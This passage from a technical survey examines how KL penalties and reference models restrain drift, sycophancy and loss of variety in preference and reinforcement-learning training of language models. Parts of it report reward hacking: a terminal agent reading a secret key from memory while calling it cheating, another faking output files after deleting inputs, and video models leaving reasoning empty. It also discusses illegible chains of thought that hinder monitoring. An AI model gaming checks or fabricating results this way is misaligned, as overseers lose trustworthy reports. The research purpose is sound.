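The simplest addition is a supervised loss, $-\log\pi(y_w)$, which directly rewards the policy for keeping the preferred response likely. This loss is 0.06 for the policy that usually corrects the user and 5.1 for the one that writes nonsense, two policies that DPO could not distinguish. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the pairs increased refusals more. If the preferred responses flatter the user, the supervised term also trains the policy to flatter.

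Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that this addition does not solve overoptimisation in general. Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one function in DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, it uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

This corresponds to penalising the chi-squared and KL divergences together. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an ordinary KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ lets the policy multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. With the chi-squared term added, the limit is of the order of $1 + 1/\beta$, or 11.

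Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses, two of them too rare to appear in the comparisons. One rare response is excellent and the other is bad, but the data cannot show which is which, and the fitted reward ranks the bad one higher. The figures below follow from their formulas with ten comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Common, decent response | Rare, bad response | True average reward |
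|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| Chi-squared version | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

The decent response beat its rival in the comparisons, yet DPO made it much less likely. The fitted reward was wrong under both methods, but the error affected the chi-squared version less. Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, their method performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula holds and that the network can represent the best policy.

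In practice the gains have been uneven. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same Llama model with each method at $\beta = 0.05$. GPT-4 judged the outputs for all three columns. The first two columns give win rates in per cent, and the third gives a score.

| | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
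| DPO with a length correction | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| Chi-squared version | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| Reweighted pairs | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

The chi-squared version was best on one benchmark and worst on another. Its main advantage should appear at low $\beta$, and in the summarisation tests at $\beta = 0.01$ it was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimisation.

### Training without a reference

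Some methods drop the reference model altogether. Lee and colleagues write DPO's margin in a form that shows what then has to replace it:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

The reference term in DPO's loss sets a different margin for each pair. If the reference model already strongly favours the preferred response, DPO still pushes the policy to favour it more. SimPO uses one fixed margin instead, and compares average log probabilities per token so that longer responses are not at a disadvantage. It therefore pushes little on pairs where the policy already exceeds that margin by a lot. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses, and CPO compares their probabilities. Both add a supervised loss on the preferred response, which partly limits how far the policy drifts.

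Lee and colleagues report that SimPO scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ahead of DPO's 40.3%. ORPO and CPO scored 28.5% and 28.9%, not much above the starting model's 26.0%. SimPO's result shows that a good benchmark score doesn't require a reference in the loss. However, all these runs started from a capable chat model, and a short run from good weights limits drift even without a reference.

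### Sycophancy and variety after DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu, Nguyen, Lee and their respective colleagues all trained DPO policies at several values of $\beta$, but they mainly reported win rates and drift. A win rate from an automated judge could rise even as a model became more flattering or more repetitive. None of the studies of sycophancy and variety described earlier changed $\beta$ alone in DPO. Slocum and colleagues come closest for variety, but they raised only the weight on entropy, so their results don't show what raising $\beta$ itself would do.

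There is reason to doubt that $\beta$ offers much control over sycophancy. Hardly any of the OLMo 3 training pairs that Blank and colleagues studied contained a challenge from the user. The reference terms in the loss applied only to the training pairs, so they placed little direct limit on how the model answered a user who asked "Are you sure?"

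## Choosing, moving or removing the reference

A penalty for drifting from the reference model protects that model's habits, good or bad. Developers therefore have to decide which earlier model to use as the reference, whether to replace it during training, and whether they need one at all.

### What each candidate passes on

A pretrained reference offers the most variety but is a mixed choice for limiting sycophancy. In Yang and colleagues' tests, pretrained models sided with the user's opinions less often than their supervised versions did, but gave up correct answers more often when challenged. A pretrained reference also pulls the policy towards the style of web text rather than that of chat replies.

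The policy normally starts as the supervised model, so a pretrained reference penalises it from the first step. If the supervised model has a KL divergence of 20 nats from the pretrained one, a policy trained at $\beta = 0.05$ starts with a penalty of one reward point. It can reduce that penalty by unlearning some of what the demonstrations taught.

A supervised reference avoids this conflict and keeps the policy close to readable replies. But the policy also inherits any loss of variety caused by training on the demonstrations. In the OLMo 3 Think models, that training removed more than 60% of the pretrained model's variety.

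An earlier chat model is a suitable reference for a small update to an existing product, because the penalty preserves the behaviour users already know. But the penalty also preserves the flattery and stock phrases that earlier reward training added.

### Mixing in pretraining text

InstructGPT's developers found that reward training made the model worse at some standard language tests, even with the KL penalty. The losses appeared in reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), in choosing sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag), and in translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues responded by adding a third term to the objective:

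$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a passage from the original pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training rewards the policy for predicting such passages well. Adding this term reduced the drops in performance on all the tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, although the model still scored below GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

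The team tried the simpler approach of raising $\beta$, but even at 100 times the default value, the penalty did not fully restore the reading-comprehension scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. Replacing the supervised reference with GPT-3 itself gave similar results.

This is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the two models only on responses that the policy writes to the prompts in reward training, so a skill that those prompts rarely call for can decay with little increase in the penalty. The pretraining term is computed on a vast range of text that doesn't depend on what the policy currently writes. Lambert points out that minimising this kind of loss amounts to minimising a forward KL divergence from the data.

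The method is less promising for chat behaviour. Pretraining text can help preserve the model's knowledge and grammar, but it contains few examples of an assistant correcting a mistaken user. The tests that Ouyang and colleagues used to choose $\gamma$ also did not measure flattery or variety.

### What happens when the reference moves

A fixed reference can slow learning, because as the policy improves, it moves further from the reference and the penalty takes up a growing share of the objective. Liu, Diao and colleagues ran into this problem in *ProRL* (2025), a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. From time to time they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which returned the measured divergence to nearly zero and let learning continue. According to *ARMOR*, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also updated their reference periodically,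 with $\beta = 0.001$.

The tilted distribution shows how much freedom each replacement gives. Suppose training reaches its optimum before every reset. The first stage multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The second stage multiplies the result by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $n$ stages

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{n r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. This is the distribution that a single run would reach with a coefficient of $\beta/n$. Ten stages at $\beta = 1$ therefore restrain the policy no more than one stage at $\beta = 0.1$.

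In the earlier brain-myth example, with its slight reward for agreement and its rare, high-scoring string of nonsense, repeated stages at $\beta = 1$ give these results:

| Stages | Correction | Agreement | Nonsense | Drift from latest reference | Drift from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% | 0.000002% | 0.03 nats | 0.03 nats |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0.005% | 0.02 nats | 0.39 nats |
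| 8 | 1% | 45% | 54% | 0.68 nats | 10.9 nats |
| 10 | 0.006% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.05 nats | 20.6 nats |

No stage moves the policy more than 0.7 nats from its current reference, and the ten drifts add up to only 1.4 nats. A developer who watched only the divergence from the latest reference would see nothing alarming while the model went from a balanced mixture to gibberish. Anyone who resets the reference should therefore keep the original model and measure drift from that as well. A real run would easily sample the agreeing reply, though it might never sample the nonsense string.

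Resetting the reference is much safer when the reward comes from a check that marks answers correctly. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, repeated tilting only removes wrong answers, which limits the total drift. A reference model that solves a problem with probability $p$ would end at most $\ln(1/p)$ nats from where it started, or 1.39 nats if it initially solved the problem a quarter of the time. With a learned reward, the limit is the drift needed to write only the highest-scoring string.

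Direct preference optimisation can use a moving reference too. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced TR-DPO, which either copies the policy into the reference every fixed number of steps or blends a little of the policy's weights into the reference more often. It achieved higher win rates than ordinary DPO. A full copy resets the margin $m$ to zero for every pair. In the earlier DPO example, where the push had faded to 0.012, a reset would return it to 0.05, and the policy would start widening the gap between the two responses again. If the labels favour flattery, each reset renews the push towards it.

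Elastic Reset instead moves the policy back toward the original model. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues kept a running average of the policy's weights during training. At each reset, they replaced the policy with this average and restarted the average from the original model. Each reset removes some recent drift but keeps part of what the policy has learned. Drift can still build up between resets and over a long run, because the policy never returns all the way to the original.

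### Collapse onto familiar shortcuts

*ARMOR* tested whether a recent, high-quality reference would prevent a long run from deteriorating. The team first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty. Its accuracy on competition problems peaked at step 140 and then fell, even though its reward on the training problems kept rising. The team then made the step-140 model the reference and resumed training from it with different penalties.

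Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. With the original pretrained model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

After 100 more steps, the larger coefficients had greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence, which the penalty measures. The forward divergence had fallen much more slowly, so the paper concludes that the policy had collapsed onto a few shortcuts that the reference model already used. The penalty for such a collapse can be very small. If the reference took a shortcut in one solution out of five, a policy that always took it would diverge from the reference by 1.6 nats and incur a penalty of 0.16 points at $\beta = 0.1$.

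The proposed remedy keeps the reference model but drops the penalty. For each problem, it adds one correct solution from the reference model to the policy's own group of solutions, so the policy keeps training on methods it might otherwise have abandoned. A second change optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference instead of the policy alone. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy rose from 37.1% at the earlier peak to 43.0%. With another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 37.0% to 48.1%. The team selected its checkpoints on that examination, which may inflate both gains, but accuracy also rose by 2.9 and 6.4 points on the 2025 examination.

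Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave better results than keeping it fixed. These runs all used the reference's correct solutions but no KL penalty, so they do not show how well replacing the reference would work with a penalty.

The quality of the chosen checkpoint also mattered. The method improved even a model that had already deteriorated by step 200, but that model never did as well as the one restarted from step 140. A developer who resets the reference after the damage has begun makes the damaged model the new standard. In mathematics, developers can catch the damage in time by watching for a falling test score. Chat developers would need equally prompt tests for flattery and repetition.

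### Why some recipes have no penalty

Developers who train on verifiable rewards often remove the penalty. According to Lambert, the main reason is that these rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models.

The penalty can also slow learning, for example when a model needs to write thousands of words of reasoning that its reference would rarely produce. If the model drifts by 0.1 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, the total is 1,000 nats. At $\beta = 0.001$, subtracting the penalty from the reward would cancel a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *ARMOR* mentions that reasoning recipes often place the penalty in the loss instead, to avoid penalising long responses.

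*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, describes a stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code and tool use. The developers removed the KL term for this stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The $\beta$ still in their formula, set to 2, limits the mismatch between the software that writes the responses and the software that updates the weights, rather than weighting a KL term. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and a token has no effect on the update if one probability is more than twice the other.

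*Kimi K3* (2026) presents an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Lambert reports that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer through typed commands, with and without a KL penalty. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to zero. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard benchmark, compared with 21% for the model it started from.

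Ivison and colleagues stabilised training by other means. They calculated the model's output scores with greater numerical precision, compared 32 attempts at each task instead of 8, and ignored tokens whose probabilities differed too much between the two pieces of software. Instability grew once a task required more than 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. This suggests that much of the instability came from small mismatches that accumulated over long tasks, which a reference model does not correct. The rule for ignoring tokens does not hold the policy near its starting point either, because, like PPO's limit on each update, it compares the policy with a recent version of itself.

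Training without a penalty can also fail. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), models learned to answer questions about the layout of spaces in videos. Removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests the cause may be specific to this kind of problem.

### What a check misses

The quality of a verifiable reward depends on its check. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to audit their automatically generated tasks. It flagged 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer. The team repaired these tasks where it could, but its trained model still attempted some shortcuts on the benchmark. In a code-breaking task, the model read the secret key from the program's memory and submitted the result, even though its reasoning described this as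 cheating. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then made placeholder files and wrote the expected figures by hand. Both attempts scored zero.

The video models left the reasoning section empty and still earned the reward for correct formatting. When the developers added a reward for length, some responses repeated the empty sections.

Even a perfect check rewards only correctness, not variety. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics with a KL penalty towards the starting model. They counted the different final answers each model gave throughout training and compared this with the number found by drawing equally many samples from the starting model. The trained models gave fewer different answers, even to questions they had never solved, and eventually solved fewer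 of the training questions than repeated sampling from the starting model did.

When every answer to a question is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so they don't push the policy in any direction. Only the penalty still acts directly on that question, and it pulls the policy back towards the starting model. The loss on unsolved questions must therefore come from narrowing that spread from questions the model had solved, and the penalty was too weak to undo it.

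Song and colleagues reduced the narrowing by rewarding rare answers. In one version, an answer that has already appeared $N$ times earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ minus a constant. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive until the answer has appeared four times and negative after that. Another version penalises answers that are repeated within the same group of samples. Both improved accuracy over several attempts in nearly every comparison. Both methods require counting answers, which is easy for mathematics problems, where the starting models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, but would be harder for replies to a request for advice.

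Stopping earlier may also preserve variety. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, single-attempt accuracy on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

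Most of the later training went to problems the model could already solve. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is almost 100%, so more practice on that problem can only narrow the range of solutions. When Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, the trained model solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the starting model did on difficult tests.

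### Unreadable reasoning

The best-known loss of readability under a verifiable reward occurred in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model became much better at reasoning but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages, often English and Chinese.

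This run used a small penalty, with $\beta = 0.001$, which left the model a lot of room to drift from the reference. Suppose that each switch of language adds 5 nats of drift. If the developers subtracted the penalty from the reward, twenty switches would lower the reward by 0.1 points, while a correct answer would add a full point. The pretrained reference had also learned from text in many languages and had not been trained to keep to one.

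For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples of reasoning. They also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy, so mixing languages may have helped the model somewhat.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 later models and found that reinforcement learning often made their reasoning illegible too, although their final answers remained easy to read. Claude models were an exception. Because the study compared finished models, it cannot show how much a stronger penalty would have helped. But since a model with illegible reasoning can still give fluent replies, anyone who relies on reading that reasoning, for instance to look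 for signs of cheating, would need to test its legibility separately.

### Restraint without a penalty

Reinforcement learning limits drift somewhat even when $\beta$ is zero. The policy learns from its own responses, so it can reinforce only what it already writes at least occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from another source, by contrast, can push the model towards text it would almost never have produced.

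Suppose a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps those correct solutions in their original proportions and drops the rest, which gives a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the original model. If the model instead learns to always reproduce a teacher's solution that it would have written once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

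Lambert describes evidence for this tendency from *RL's Razor*, a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. Among the policies that do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original model. *RL's Razor* measured drift as the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on prompts from the new task. A curve based on drift alone accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot about older tasks ($R^2 = 0.96$), so developers can estimate forgetting without retesting every old skill. Training on the model's own samples explained reinforcement learning's whole advantage over supervised fine-tuning, while learning from bad examples as well as good ones made no detectable difference.

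Lambert cites a separate experiment in which researchers trained a model to navigate using images, then changed how it had to give directions, from compass points to left and right. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

This restraint tends to keep drift small but doesn't cap it. Lambert shows an OLMo 2 run without a penalty in which drift rose and then levelled off while the reward climbed, and calls this a healthy pattern. But the same reliance on the model's own samples also helps common correct answers displace rarer ones. If the model in the example came to write only one solution, which it originally wrote in 2% of its attempts, it would drift by 3.9 nats instead of the minimum of 1.39.

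### Human preferences and the final chat stage

A reward model trained on human preferences weakens this protection. When a check gives every correct answer the same score, the model has little left to learn once it succeeds reliably. A learned reward can always rank one good reply slightly above another, so training keeps changing the policy. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised policies continued to drift after their real quality had peaked, although they too learned only from their own samples. A penalty might have done little more than stop those runs early, but without one, somebody has to decide when to stop.

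Staying close to the original model would not prevent sycophancy, because agreeing with the user takes little drift if the supervised model already does so often. A training method that favours small changes to the model when earning reward will soon learn to agree. *RL's Razor* measured forgetting, the loss of ability on earlier tasks, and a model could keep all its abilities and still be sycophantic.

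Reports on recent models give much less detail about restraint at this stage than about reasoning. *GLM-5* describes a separate stage of general reinforcement learning covering factual accuracy, fluency, empathy, writing and role-play. Its rewards combine fixed rules, learned reward models and language models acting as judges. The developers acknowledge that the learned reward models are easier to exploit and that the judges give noisier scores. They also include replies by human experts as examples of style, because training on model-written replies alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic text. The report gives no KL coefficient or figure for drift for this stage, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developers used a penalty.

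Kimi K3's post-training also included reinforcement learning on general tasks. If Lambert's description applies to that part of the training, the model's developers trained chat behaviour without a reference model. We still couldn't tell how this affected flattery or variety, because nobody has published a matching version trained with a reference penalty. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update don't mention a penalty.

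GLM-5's developers did use frozen earlier models in their last stage of training. Learning one skill after another had worn away some of the earlier ones, so they trained the policy to match saved versions of itself from the supervised, reasoning and general stages. For each kind of prompt, the policy wrote a response and the saved model that had trained on such prompts scored every token:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

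This reward is the log-ratio from the KL penalty with its sign reversed. Its average over the policy's next-token choices is minus the KL divergence from the saved model, so the KL penalty is the only reward in this stage. Using several saved models lets training recover the skill each one learned best, which a single reference cannot do. But the method also restores habits. If the general stage had made the model more flattering, matching the model saved from that stage would bring back the flattery.
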